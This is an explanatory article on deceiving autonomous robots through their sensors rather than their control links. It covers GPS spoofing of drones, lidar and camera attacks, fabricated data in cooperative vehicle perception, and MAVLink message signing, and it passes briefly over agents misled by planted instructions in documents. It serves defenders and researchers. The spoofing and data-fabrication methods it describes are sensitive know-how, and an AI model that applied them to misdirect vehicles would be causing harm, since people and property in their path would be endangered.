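# Attacks on a robot's onboard autonomy rather than its control link

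## How a robot turns sensor readings into movement, and where it can be deceived

An autonomous robot's own sensors and software determine how it moves, with a person supervising from a distance or not at all. Delivery drones, driverless taxis and many factory robots fit this description. An attacker can misdirect such a robot by breaking into its control channel, the link over which an operator or server sends it commands and receives its data. An attack on onboard autonomy instead falsifies what the robot senses, so that its onboard software, the autonomy stack, produces the wrong movement. This requires no password or malicious code, because a false satellite signal, readings from a disturbed sensor, a printed pattern or a misleading piece of text reaches the software through the inputs it normally uses.

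### From sensor reading to motor command

Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which no pilot steers, is a convenient example. It carries up to five pounds, climbs vertically on six propellers, switches to winged flight for the cruise and drops the parcel from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Amazon keeps the details of its software private, but the general design of such software is well documented. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes five modules that drones, ground robots and self-driving cars share: perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control. The makers of PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, publish a detailed account of their version.

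Localisation is the drone's estimate of its own position, heading and speed. It uses a receiver for global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses acceleration and rotation. It usually also uses a compass, a barometer and a sensor that measures distance to the ground. None of these is good enough alone. The IMU takes readings very often, but its small errors add up within seconds. Satellite positions don't accumulate errors like this, but they arrive less often and can be off by metres.

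PX4 combines the readings in an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for merging noisy measurements, which outputs orientation, velocity and position. The filter first predicts the drone's new state from the previous one and the latest IMU data. When another sensor reports, the filter corrects the prediction. For a single quantity such as height, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

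where K, the gain, lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the filter rates the sensor as more precise than the prediction. If the prediction is 60 metres, the distance sensor reports 58 and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 59.4 metres. Nothing in this arithmetic tests whether the measurement is true. Practical filters do discard readings that fall too far from the prediction, which removes gross errors and lets modest ones through.

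How much the drone depends on any one sensor varies with the quantity being estimated. PX4's *Using the ECL EKF* lists the inputs the filter needs before it will start, including IMU data and a source of heading. With only the required inputs, the filter estimates rotation, vertical speed and vertical position. Horizontal position requires another source, which for most outdoor drones is the satellite receiver.

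The perception module describes the robot's surroundings. It takes readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing laser pulses) and produces a list of objects or a map of free and occupied space. When an obstacle or a failure forces the MK30 down early, its perception system scans for a clear landing spot. One sensor can serve two modules. The MK30's predecessor, for example, used lidar to estimate its altitude, which is a localisation task.

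Prediction extrapolates the movement of other things, such as a helicopter overhead or a dog crossing the garden. Planning uses the destination, the estimated position and the map of obstacles to produce a path, and revises it when something unexpected appears. Control turns that path into motor commands. A controller compares a setpoint, the state the drone should be in, with the estimated state, and adjusts the motors to reduce the difference. According to Zhang and colleagues, a drone's controller typically runs 100 to 250 times a second to follow the path, and the inner loop that keeps the aircraft stable runs 400 times a second in PX4.

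The controller steers by the drone's estimated position, so an error in the estimate puts the drone off course. Suppose localisation places the drone five metres east of where it really is. The controller, working as designed, moves the drone until the estimate lies on the planned path. The drone is then five metres west of the path, although the software computes an error of zero.

A hacker who goes by the name Zoz made much the same point in a 2019 conference keynote, *Security Vulnerabilities of Autonomous, Unmanned and Driverless Vehicles*, predicting that successful attacks would mostly subvert state estimation. Zoz described a vehicle's logic as a stack of layers, with stability at the bottom, followed by collision avoidance, navigation and the mission. An attack on a low layer defeats everything above it, although engineers put more work into making the low layers robust. One example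 was a lifesaving drone that flew a circuit of GPS waypoints without collision avoidance and depended on a single sensor for its high-level logic. The MK30 is better equipped than that drone because it has onboard perception.

Zhang and colleagues stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives the merging of sensor data and the later modules, and changes what the vehicle physically does. For example, a phantom object that appears in a single camera frame may be gone before the planner reacts to it.

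### How a robotaxi and a robot arm differ

The same five modules appear in other robots with different sensors behind them and different weight on each.

| Module | Delivery drone | Robotaxi | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Localisation | Satellite receiver, IMU, compass, barometer | Satellite receiver, plus cameras or lidar matched to a detailed map | Angle sensors in the joints |
| Perception | Cameras, distance sensors | Cameras, lidar, radar | Cameras over the work area, sometimes touch or force sensors |
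| Prediction | Little, in open air | Paths of cars, cyclists and pedestrians | Little, unless people work alongside |
| Planning | Route and landing spot | Lane, speed, gaps in traffic | Path of the gripper |
| Control | Propeller speeds | Steering, throttle, brakes | Joint motors |

A robotaxi has to determine which lane it is in, so it relies heavily on sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. It also has to track other road users and predict where they will go, so false objects can cause harm in a way that is hardly possible with a drone flying over rooftops. A robotaxi can usually brake to a halt when its inputs stop making sense, while a drone has to keep flying until it finds somewhere to land.

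A robot arm stands on a fixed base and gets its position from its joints, so false satellite signals don't affect it. But it can misperceive the workpiece or the person next to it. Harm comes through contact. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, cites a technical specification for collaborative robots that tabulates how much force, pressure and energy a human body can take. Some newer arms replace the separate modules with one learned model that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movement.

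### Forged commands and false readings

One way to make the drone deliver its parcel to the wrong garden is to pose as the operator and send a new destination over the control channel. The drone's sensors still read correctly, and it flies accurately to the wrong address. The usual defense is cryptographic authentication, which lets the drone reject commands from anyone who lacks the right key.

The other way is to falsify the drone's position and leave the operator's command unchanged. The drone then flies towards the correct coordinates but arrives in the wrong place. Authenticating the command does not help, because the command is genuine. The operator may not notice either, because the screen normally shows the drone's own estimate of its position, and the flight looks normal if that estimate matches the planned route. An investigator reading the logs afterwards would find a foreign command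 in the first case but might find nothing odd in this one.

An attacker can block what a robot senses by *jamming*, which drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver loses it, or falsify it by *spoofing*, which supplies a false signal that the sensor accepts as real. Both terms come from radio, but researchers also use them for lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The difference matters to a defender because software can easily detect a missing signal and respond with a fallback such as an early landing, while a spoofed signal triggers no fallback unless another reading contradicts it.

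An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a learned model, meaning software that learned its task from training data, gets it wrong. An *adversarial patch* is a visible printed or displayed pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, that has this effect when a camera sees it. The camera takes an accurate picture of the patch, but the model misinterprets the picture, so checking the camera would find no fault.

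### Why autonomy moves the target

Jamming the radio link is the obvious way to stop a drone flown by a pilot, but a drone that navigates and lands using its own software can carry on without the link. Cutting the link removes the operator's view and chance to intervene, which may even suit an attacker. Anyone who still wants to stop the drone has to damage it physically or interfere with what its sensors take in.

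Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported a warning from the Ukrainian defence technology adviser Serhii Beskrestnov that Russian attack drones can now navigate using stored images of the terrain. Ukrainian forces can jam satellite signals, but this is less effective against such a drone because it relies more on its camera and stored images.

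Maurin (2026), who served at a command post near Pokrovsk, argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* that deception used to target the enemy commander and must now also target the "entire automated chain of sensing, classification, and decision", including how fast it produces decisions. He wants armies to judge a deception by whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the decoy cost, and by whether it gives their own forces freedom of action. The essay is commentary, published in October in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defence and strategy.

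Maurin supports the economic half of his argument by citing media reports that unarmed decoys, which look like armed drones on radar, made up half of the Russian swarms launched at Ukraine. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. He has much less evidence for the half about autonomy. The deception he witnessed was a fake radio call that drew human soldiers out of a bunker to check on it. He acknowledges that the effect on automated classifiers is his proposal, not something he observed, and that not every targeting chain is automated. He also founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The essay is best read as a plausible account of what the incentives favor.

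Armies appear to be acting on those incentives. In June 2026 the broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Russian forces had begun painting trucks in bold stripes, which experts interpreted as an attempt to confuse the image recognition on Ukrainian drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes a truck look unlike anything in the classifier's training images, but that any one pattern would work only briefly, until the classifier was retrained to recognize it. The report included no measured success rate.

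The shift to onboard autonomy is also incomplete. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's Radionavigation Lab at UT Austin, notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. Where a person watches the video, a disguise has to fool that person as well as the software, and Humphreys thinks a human would easily see through striped paint. For the foreseeable future, defenders have to protect both the control link and the sensors.

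### Accident or attack

Engineers traditionally separate safety, which deals with accidental faults such as a failed part or a software bug, from security, which deals with deliberate acts. Feng and colleagues observe that the distinction blurs once a machine can move, because an attacker's laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure in a lidar-based system, and either can lead to a collision.

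Two accidental crashes of Amazon drones closely resemble attacks. On 16 December 2024, an MK30 coming in to land at a test range in Oregon cut power to all six propellers 217 feet above the ground. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report, attributes both crashes to faulty lidar readings that indicated the drones were already on the ground. The software then switched off the motors, as it should after a landing.

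The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American aviation accidents, gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. Bloomberg wrote that the update had made the sensors more susceptible to rain, but FLYING reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The earlier drone had two switches on its underside that closed on contact with the ground, and its software confirmed a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. People familiar with the programme told Bloomberg that such a backup might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches.

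The accident involved no attacker and no wrong command. An attacker who could produce the same false altitude would presumably have got the same result, since the software did not handle malicious errors differently from accidental ones. Accident records can therefore help people who defend robots see which single readings a machine acts on without confirmation.

Accident statistics are a poorer guide to the risk of attack. If two sensors each fail once in 10,000 flights, independently of each other, both will fail on the same flight about once in 100 million. That figure is wrong if one cause can affect both sensors, and an attacker will look for such a cause. Common causes also arise by accident. In the Oregon crashes, two aircraft running the same updated software failed within minutes of each other.

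Outside observers often cannot tell which kind of event has occurred. Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that on 20 November 2026 another Amazon drone struck a fibre-optic cable and a garage while taking off in a Detroit suburb, then became entangled in power lines. The Federal Aviation Administration is investigating and has not established a cause. An undetected cable, a wrong position estimate, a gust of wind or a control fault could each leave much the same wreckage. To tell them apart, investigators need a record of both the raw sensor readings and the estimates the software derived from them.

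## Sorting inputs: what secure communications can and cannot protect

Cryptographic authentication is a good defence against forged commands, but it does not secure the whole drone, because it protects some inputs very well and others not at all.

Secure communication assures a receiver that a message came from its stated sender (authentication), that nobody altered it on the way (integrity), that it is not a recording of an old message (freshness), and that outsiders cannot read it (confidentiality). These assurances don't cover whether the contents are true.

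### How a message tag works

The standard tool for authentication and integrity is a message authentication code. NIST's *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2024), a draft from the American standards institute, defines it as a mechanism that uses a secret key to produce and verify a tag, which makes unauthorised changes detectable. The sender runs the message and key through a function whose output looks random, and attaches the result as the tag. The receiver repeats the calculation with the same key and compares the two tags. If anyone has changed one digit of the destination, the tags will almost certainly differ and the receiver drops the message.

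An attacker who lacks the key and cannot break the function has to guess. A tag of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each guess succeeds with probability

1 / 2^n

*RFC 4493* specifies AES-CMAC, a message authentication scheme whose tag is 128 bits long by default, so each guess at a tag has about a 3 × 10^-39 chance of being correct. An attacker who had made a billion guesses a second since the Big Bang would have had roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance of success.

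Many small drones exchange messages with their ground stations using a protocol called MAVLink, and its second version offers message signing. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, both ends store the same 32-byte key, and the sender computes

tag = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + packet + link number + timestamp)

where SHA-256 is a standard hash function and + joins the pieces end to end. Forty-eight bits is much shorter than 128, and shorter than the 64 bits that standard guidance recommends against guessing. The chance per try is about 3.6 × 10^-15. But the attacker has to send every guess to the drone, and at 1,000 forged packets a second one would get through about every 9,000 years on average. For a link to a small aircraft that is plenty.

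A valid tag does not prove that a message is recent. An attacker could record a genuine command to land and retransmit it the next day with its tag. MAVLink guards against this with the timestamp, which must rise with every message on a link. The receiver discards a packet if its timestamp is older than the previous packet's or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. The tag covers the timestamp, so an attacker cannot update it without the key.

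Signing leaves the message readable. The PX4 autopilot's guide, *MAVLink Message Signing*, points out that an eavesdropper can still read the telemetry, commands and missions. Confidentiality requires encrypting the link as well.

The guide also lists several gaps unrelated to the arithmetic. All the devices on a drone's network share one key, including the ground station, the autopilot and any camera that exchanges messages with them. Each can sign as any of the others, so a valid tag shows only that a message came from some device holding the key. The key is stored on a memory card that anyone with physical access can read or remove. PX4 also accepts a few kinds of message unsigned, because the equipment that sends them often cannot sign.

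One of those exceptions is for warnings about other aircraft, which PX4 accepts unsigned only on a link that the owner has set aside for a traffic receiver. If PX4 accepted unsigned warnings on every link, anyone on a telemetry or network link could insert fake aircraft into the drone's traffic avoidance.

### Where the signature begins

Cryptography can also protect readings inside the drone. A gyroscope chip could attach an authentication tag to each reading it sends, and the autopilot could then reject readings inserted on the wiring between them. But the chip can only tag a reading after it has converted physical motion into a number, and the deception takes place during that conversion. Light arriving at a camera and vibration arriving at a gyroscope carry no tags, because there is no sender to attach them.

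A secure processor will sign a sensor reading whether it is true or false. In one demonstration, researchers used electromagnetic waves to make software reading a thermocouple, an electrical thermometer, display −1,409°F, which is about 950 degrees below absolute zero. An authentication tag on that reading would still have verified. A check for physically impossible values would have caught the reading, but it would miss one that was wrong by ten degrees.

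The faulty altitude readings in Amazon's Oregon crashes would have passed authentication too, because they came from the drones' own lidar.

### Sensors that respond to the wrong thing

*Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways a physical signal can corrupt a sensor reading. It starts from a sensor's intended job, such as recording audible sound. Every sensor also responds to things its designers did not intend, and the resulting security risk is an *out-of-band vulnerability*.

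Some of these vulnerabilities are *out-of-range*, meaning that the signal is of the right physical kind but too strong, or at a frequency outside the design limits. Microphones, for example, pick up ultrasound as well as audible sound. Others are *cross-field*, meaning that the sensor responds to a kind of energy it wasn't designed to measure. Laser light can produce a signal in a miniature microphone, and sound can shake the moving parts of a miniature gyroscope so that it registers rotation that isn't happening.

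Manufacturers cannot eliminate all of these weaknesses. Amplifiers distort signals that are too strong, wires act as antennas, and shielding that blocks a hostile signal may also weaken the one the sensor is meant to measure. Xiao and colleagues add that factory tests mostly check accuracy, using the signals the sensor is supposed to receive. Tests for electromagnetic interference do cover unwanted signals, but only in certain frequency ranges. As a result, the datasheet that a drone builder consults doesn't list these weaknesses.

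Attackers also face physical limits. In their survey, Xiao and colleagues graded published attacks by range, cost and size of equipment, and found that radio-wave attacks generally worked only at short range and often needed bulky gear. The longest demonstrated range for an acoustic attack on a sensor other than a microphone was 7.7 metres. A cruising drone flies well beyond that range, so it is exposed only during take-off, delivery and landing. Xiao and colleagues also caution that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack, which can make it look more practical than it is.

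Two important kinds of deception fall outside this class. False lidar pulses are in-band because a lidar is designed to receive laser pulses. Adversarial examples exploit the learned model rather than the sensor.

A lidar supplies its own light, so it can vary its pulses unpredictably and ignore echoes that do not match. This partial defence resembles authentication, and Xiao and colleagues include it in their review. An ordinary camera has no equivalent because it relies on light from the scene.

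### Why a learned model needs a different kind of defence

Even when a drone's sensors work and their readings are accurate, the drone depends on a learned model to interpret them. The usual practices of communications security are poorly suited to protecting that interpretation.

Software that checks an authentication tag follows an exact rule, which is to recompute the tag, accept a match and reject anything else, so testers can compare the program with the rule. Nobody can write such a rule for recognising a "pedestrian" or a "clear landing spot", so developers supply labelled pictures and measure how often the model agrees with the labels. In flight, the software has no labels to check its answer against. Bulusu (2025), in *Resilience and Fault Tolerance in Cyber-Physical Systems*, argues that learned components are so sensitive to unfamiliar and manipulated inputs that engineers cannot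 rely on traditional verification alone and have to monitor the system while it runs.

The grounds for confidence differ too. Trust in a tag rests on the counting argument above and on the mathematical difficulty of forging the output of a function that cryptographers have attacked in public for many years. Someone might break the function one day, but until then every attacker faces the same odds. Trust in a perception defence rests instead on a measured error rate, such as nine attacks in ten caught with a few false alarms. That rate describes the attacks in the test, and an attacker who knows the defence will look for one that the test left out. Researchers call this an *adaptive attack*.

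Engineers can usually fix a protocol flaw by correcting the code or replacing a stolen key. A model that misclassifies a pattern as a road has no faulty line of code to correct. Its developers can retrain it on that pattern, as Humphreys expects armies to do with striped trucks, but it may still misclassify other patterns. Flaws in a sensor's physics are even harder to fix, because a software update cannot change the chip itself. When researchers reported that sound could influence certain accelerometers, one manufacturer responded with advice on how to mount the chip on its circuit board.

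Giving each drone its own key limits the damage if one is stolen, because the stolen key gives no access to the other drones. But drones that run the same perception model share its mistakes even if their keys differ, and anyone who owns one of the drones can study those mistakes at leisure. Researchers have to measure case by case how well an attack transfers to a different model.

Some sensor attacks work across more devices than others. According to Xiao and colleagues, ultrasound attacks on microphones need no knowledge of the specific device, because they exploit a property that microphones generally share. Different types of motion sensor usually resonate at different frequencies, so an attack on one may not work on another. The contrast with conventional software is also only partial, because an ordinary bug affects every machine running the same version, although the same update then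 repairs them all.

### A genuine sender with a false report

Connected cars can send each other what their sensors detect, so one car can learn of a cyclist hidden from it behind a truck. This practice, called cooperative or collaborative perception, combines messages with sensor observations. The sender can sign the message, but the observation in it may still be false.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, tested how much harm one dishonest participant could do. Their attacker controls a single car in the group and cannot break the encryption or alter anyone else's messages. The attacker changes that car's lidar data before the car puts it in a protected message, so the false data arrives intact, like any other protected data.

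The researchers tried either to make a ghost vehicle appear in another car's view or to make a real one disappear. They ran 300 simulated scenarios for each aim, with three to five connected cars per scenario. When the cars shared raw lidar points, ghosts appeared in 86% of scenarios and real vehicles disappeared in 87%. When they shared feature maps, the half-processed output of a neural network, the figures were 90% and 99%. The test for a ghost was lenient, since any overlap between the detected object and the intended spot counted as a success.

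Some cars share only a list of the objects they have detected. An attacker who added a nonexistent object to this list succeeded 99% of the time. Removing a real vehicle almost never worked, because another car still reported it. So what cars share affects which attacks can succeed, regardless of encryption.

The team also recorded data from three real cars at MCity, a mock town for testing vehicles, and used it to emulate driving situations with Baidu's Apollo software. In one, the victim was turning right on a green light. With raw lidar sharing, a ghost vehicle appeared to cross its path in 76% of frames, and Apollo stopped to give way. In another, the victim was pulling out of a parking place while a car approached from behind. The attack hid that car for 45 frames and failed for the last five, but by then it was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. These emulations show that the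 software would have made the wrong decision, but no cars actually collided.

As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues had each car share a map marking the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown, then looked for contradictions, such as one car detecting a vehicle where another sees empty road. They report that this caught 91.5% of attacks with false alarms below 3%, but the detection rates they give for each type of attack in the simulated scenarios are lower, at 81% to 84%. The method needs at least one honest car with a view of the disputed spot. That was rarely a problem in the simulation, where the honest cars' maps covered almost everything within 30 metres of the victim, but it could be on a road with few connected cars.

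Two members of that team later helped develop an attack that defeated the defence. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes shifting the apparent position of a real car slightly over many frames, instead of inventing a car. The shifted outline still overlaps the true one, so checking for contradictions reveals little. Existing defences, including the 2023 one, detected fewer than 13% of these attacks. In simulated driving, making a neighbouring car seem to drift towards the victim's lane caused needless braking in 75% of scenarios.

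Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a new defence that examines individual nearby objects. It detected between 58% and 84% of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Cars in such a system exchange data 10 to 20 times a second. If the 5% applied independently to each exchange, a false alarm would occur every second or two, and a car could not sensibly brake for every one. The fall from over 90% to under 13%, when only the attack had changed, also illustrates why a measured detection rate deserves less trust than the odds of guessing a tag.

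Simpler messages raise the same problem. If a car reports a false speed or position, the car behind may have too little time to slow down. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, published in November 2026, presents a simulation framework with 76 configurable attack profiles, including ghost vehicles and false identities, and traces each from the received message to the resulting movement. Software agents face a related problem when a genuine document contains planted instructions.

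Authentication still helps in these cases, because it ties a false report to a sender. If a car's own sensors contradict a neighbour's report, the car can discount that neighbour's later reports. PX4's single shared key would not allow this, because it cannot show which device sent a message.

### The case for starting with the link

A defender with a limited budget could fairly object that most of these sensor attacks are laboratory work, while ordinary flaws in software and radio links offer an easier way in. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* gives this objection considerable support. It explains that MAVLink messages are unauthenticated and unencrypted by default, which suits development and testing. Until someone secures the link, any device that can send messages to the drone can upload a new mission, disarm the motors or end the flight. It can also send a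 false battery report that triggers an emergency landing. The report is false sensor data, but signing stops it because it travels as a message.

The American government's vulnerability database published this weakness on 31 March 2026 as a missing-authentication flaw. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail* (2026) lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, assigned by the government's industrial security team. An attacker needs access to the link to exploit it, but does not need to know how a gyroscope resonates or what a perception model gets wrong.

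The score measures how serious the flaw is, not how often attackers use it, and neither PX4 nor NIST offers a count of real attacks by route. The claim that attackers are more likely to get in through the link is therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one for any drone with an unsecured link. It is weaker once the owner has secured the link, because an attacker then has more reason to target the sensors. Bulusu reaches a compatible conclusion from a broader survey: physical attacks on sensors bypass traditional cyber defences, attacks on networks and firmware continue, and no single mechanism protects against both.

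Securing the link is also comparatively easy. Signing adds 13 bytes to a packet and requires somebody to manage keys. The owner should install the first key over a trusted connection such as a USB cable, because until a drone has a key, anyone who can reach it can install one and lock the owner out. PX4 cautions that nobody has audited its implementation of signing, although the protocol was audited when it was drafted. The alternative is an encrypted radio or a virtual private network. With authenticated encryption, either one protects all the traffic on the link and keeps it confidential.

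### Sorting the delivery drone's inputs

Securing the control link does not protect inputs that never pass through it. Xu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View*, reviewed 71 papers and found published spoofing attacks on satellite navigation receivers, lidar, cameras, motion sensors, microphones, and ultrasonic and radar sensors. They attribute the weakness of GPS to its lack of signal authentication, though some newer satellite signals are authenticated. The inputs to a typical delivery drone divide as follows.

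| Input | What cryptography can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands and new destinations | A key-holder sent them recently and nobody altered them | A stolen key, or a dishonest or mistaken key-holder |
| Software and map updates | They came from the supplier unaltered | Errors the supplier made |
| Battery reports and other internal messages | They came from a device with the key | A faulty or deceived sensor in that device |
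| Reports of other aircraft | Who sent them, if the sender can sign | A false report from a genuine sender; receivers that cannot sign |
| Satellite signals | Their origin, where the signal carries authentication | Signals without it; jamming |
| Lidar and other distance readings | They came from the drone's own sensor | False echoes, rain, misleading surfaces |
| Motion sensor, compass and barometer readings | They came from the drone's own sensor | Sound, vibration, magnetic or pressure disturbance |
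| Camera images | They came from the drone's own camera unaltered | Dazzling light, printed patterns, misleading objects or text in view |

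## False satellite positions

Most outdoor drones get their horizontal position from satellite signals, which are among the easiest of a robot's inputs to imitate. Airlines routinely encounter this kind of spoofing, and governments blame it for armed drones crossing into NATO airspace.

### From arrival times to a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a coded signal containing its position and the time of transmission. The receiver records when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. A signal from 20,000 km away takes about 67 milliseconds to arrive.

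With a perfect clock, a receiver could work out its position from three such distances. Receivers use cheap clocks, however, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as a fourth unknown, beside its three coordinates, and needs at least four satellites to solve for all of them:

measured distance to a satellite = true distance + speed of light × clock error

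The equations a receiver solves to find its position contain nothing about who sent the signals. A receiver that picks up more than four satellites can check whether the extra measurements agree with the rest, which exposes a single faulty satellite. But a complete set of false signals that agree with one another passes the check.

The real signals are also very weak when they arrive (Cockfield, 2026, *Long-Theorized GPS Weakness Exploited On Large Scale*). They are fainter than the receiver's own background noise, and the receiver finds them only by searching for a code it already knows. Governments publish the civil codes so that any manufacturer can build a receiver, but attackers can read them too. Military signals use secret codes, which outsiders cannot generate. Signal power falls with the square of distance, so an attacker's signal from 20 km away arrives a million times stronger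 than one sent with equal power from a satellite 20,000 km up.

### A threat that experts once discounted

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil aviation, considered spoofing at a conference in 2003. According to ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters and Proposal for Discussion* (2026), the conference recommended no specific countermeasures, because experts thought spoofing was "difficult" to carry out and expected normal procedures to detect it. ICAO adds that spoofing was difficult at the time.

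In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact American surveillance drone, an RQ-170. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had cut the drone's communications and fed it false GPS positions until it landed in Iran. American officials said it had malfunctioned. Nobody has independently confirmed the Iranian account, which is less plausible because a military drone would normally use encrypted GPS signals.

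Kerns, Shepard and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin provided better evidence in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of position and velocity. In a field test, they captured a small helicopter drone that used civil GPS, and the resulting navigation errors brought it down. However, they achieved only rudimentary control. To steer a captured drone to a chosen place, an attacker must also know its actual position and how its autopilot will respond.

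### Ukrainian drones over the Baltic states

In late May 2026, Lithuania said Russia was using GPS spoofing to steer Ukrainian strike drones off course and into NATO airspace. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Lithuania's count of 36 spoofing transmitters with a reach of 450 km, up from three transmitters at the start of 2025.

Three incidents preceded the statement. On 7 May a drone hit an oil depot in Latvia and exploded. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 patrolling for NATO shot down another drone over Estonia. The drone was probably Ukrainian, and no allied jet had shot down a Ukrainian drone before. The next day a drone alert sent people in Vilnius to shelters, closed the airport and emptied the Lithuanian parliament. Livingstone writes that most of the drones that had entered Baltic airspace in recent months were Ukrainian drones that Russia had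 thrown off course.

Ukraine also blames Russia, but in broader terms. Shulha (2026), in *NATO Fighters Shoot Down a Drone over Lithuania*, a Ukrainian-language report for Radio Svoboda, recalls Kyiv's position that spring that drones were straying into the Baltic states because of Russian electronic warfare, which includes jamming as well as spoofing. A drone that loses its satellite signals and continues on its motion sensors can drift across a border without receiving any false positions. Investigators would need the receiver's log to distinguish jamming from spoofing, and the log may not survive an explosion.

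It is harder still to show that Russia meant the drones to reach NATO territory. Livingstone reports that the interference spikes whenever Ukrainian drones fly towards Russian targets. That pattern fits deliberate steering, but it also fits an attempt to protect refineries and ports by pushing drones anywhere else. In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), Todd Humphreys, whose laboratory ran the Texas tests, ties much of the Russian activity directly to the war but considers interference from Kaliningrad or the Estonian border, far from the front, more likely to be offensive.

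In a contrasting case, Meduza's *Ukrainian electronic warfare apparently knocked a Russian attack drone off course* (2026) reports that President Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania identified a drone shot down over the country on 15 September as a Russian Gerbera, apparently diverted by Ukrainian interference. Ukraine had no reason to send it there, so if Nausėda is right, a diverted drone can end up over a third country without anyone intending it. Even a drone's make may be misleading about who sent it. Lithuania had warned in August that Russia might use fake Ukrainian drones against Baltic infrastructure, according to Euronews' *Russia plotting 'false flag' using Ukrainian drones, Lithuania warns* (2026).

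There is good reason to think that interference diverted drones, and some reason to think that much of the interference was spoofing, but there is little public evidence that anyone chose where the drones came down.

The 450 km figure depends on the receiver's altitude, because radio signals at these frequencies travel in nearly straight lines and the curve of the Earth limits their reach. A ground transmitter can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 410 km away, but a drone at 100 metres from only about 40 km. A transmitter in Kaliningrad can therefore affect airliners across the region without affecting most low-flying delivery drones.

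### What the interference totals count

Most of the statistics come from airliners. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) gives a total from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, that was presented at an ICAO meeting in Doha in May 2025. The total was 36,253 reported events between January 2023 and September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. Of these, 25,756 were jamming and 10,497 were spoofing.

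These reports are voluntary, and most events probably go unreported. Faqir also cites automatically recorded flight data showing 998,073 losses of GPS signal, or about 80 per 1,000 flights, which is a hundred times the reported rate. The ratio does not measure under-reporting, because the two datasets may cover different flights and a lost signal can have innocent causes. The recorded losses also exclude any spoofing that left the receiver producing a position.

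ICAO itself has collected less data. Its Asia-Pacific office told a meeting in May 2025 that it had received no incident reports since the previous year. When it asked the affected states directly, Thailand sent compiled data, and India sent hundreds of separate forms that the office could not process. Reporting also appears incomplete in Europe. RNTF, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, summarizes an *Aviation Week* article in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The summary cites a European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) figure of about 6,000 spoofing incidents for 2025 and adds that the true number is believed to be 50 times higher.

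The trend in satellite interference is easier to establish than its overall frequency. IATA's incident reports of jamming rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, and those of spoofing rose 193%, according to Creamer Media's *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. But IATA (2026) found in its February risk assessment that GPS losses per 1,000 flights rose only slightly from 2024 to 2025, although some late reports had yet to arrive. Jamming may be levelling off while spoofing continues to grow.

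Interference is much more common near Russia than the global averages. Six European states told ICAO that it had affected almost 123,000 flights. In April 2025 alone it disrupted 27.4% of flights in the region, and Charter 97 (2025) reports that authorities traced the sources to Kaliningrad, St Petersburg, Smolensk and Rostov. None of these figures includes small drones, which fly lower and rarely report anything. An operator can use the figures to predict where interference is likely, but not to estimate how often it will affect a delivery.

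### How a filter tests a new position

The Kalman filter described earlier can discard a satellite fix that falls too far from its prediction. To decide how far is too far, it divides the gap by the amount of disagreement it expects and squares the result:

score = ((fix − prediction) / combined standard deviation)²

The combined standard deviation covers the uncertainty of both the prediction and the fix. If their standard deviations are 1.2 and 1.6 metres, the combined figure is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2 metres.

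Suppose the filter predicts a position 100 metres along the route and rejects any fix that scores above 3.84. A fix at 103 metres scores (3/2)² = 2.25 and passes. A fix at 110 metres scores (10/2)² = 25 and is rejected. The threshold is 3.84 because, if the errors follow a normal distribution, a genuine fix scores above that about one time in twenty. A higher threshold rejects fewer genuine fixes but accepts false ones farther from the predicted position.

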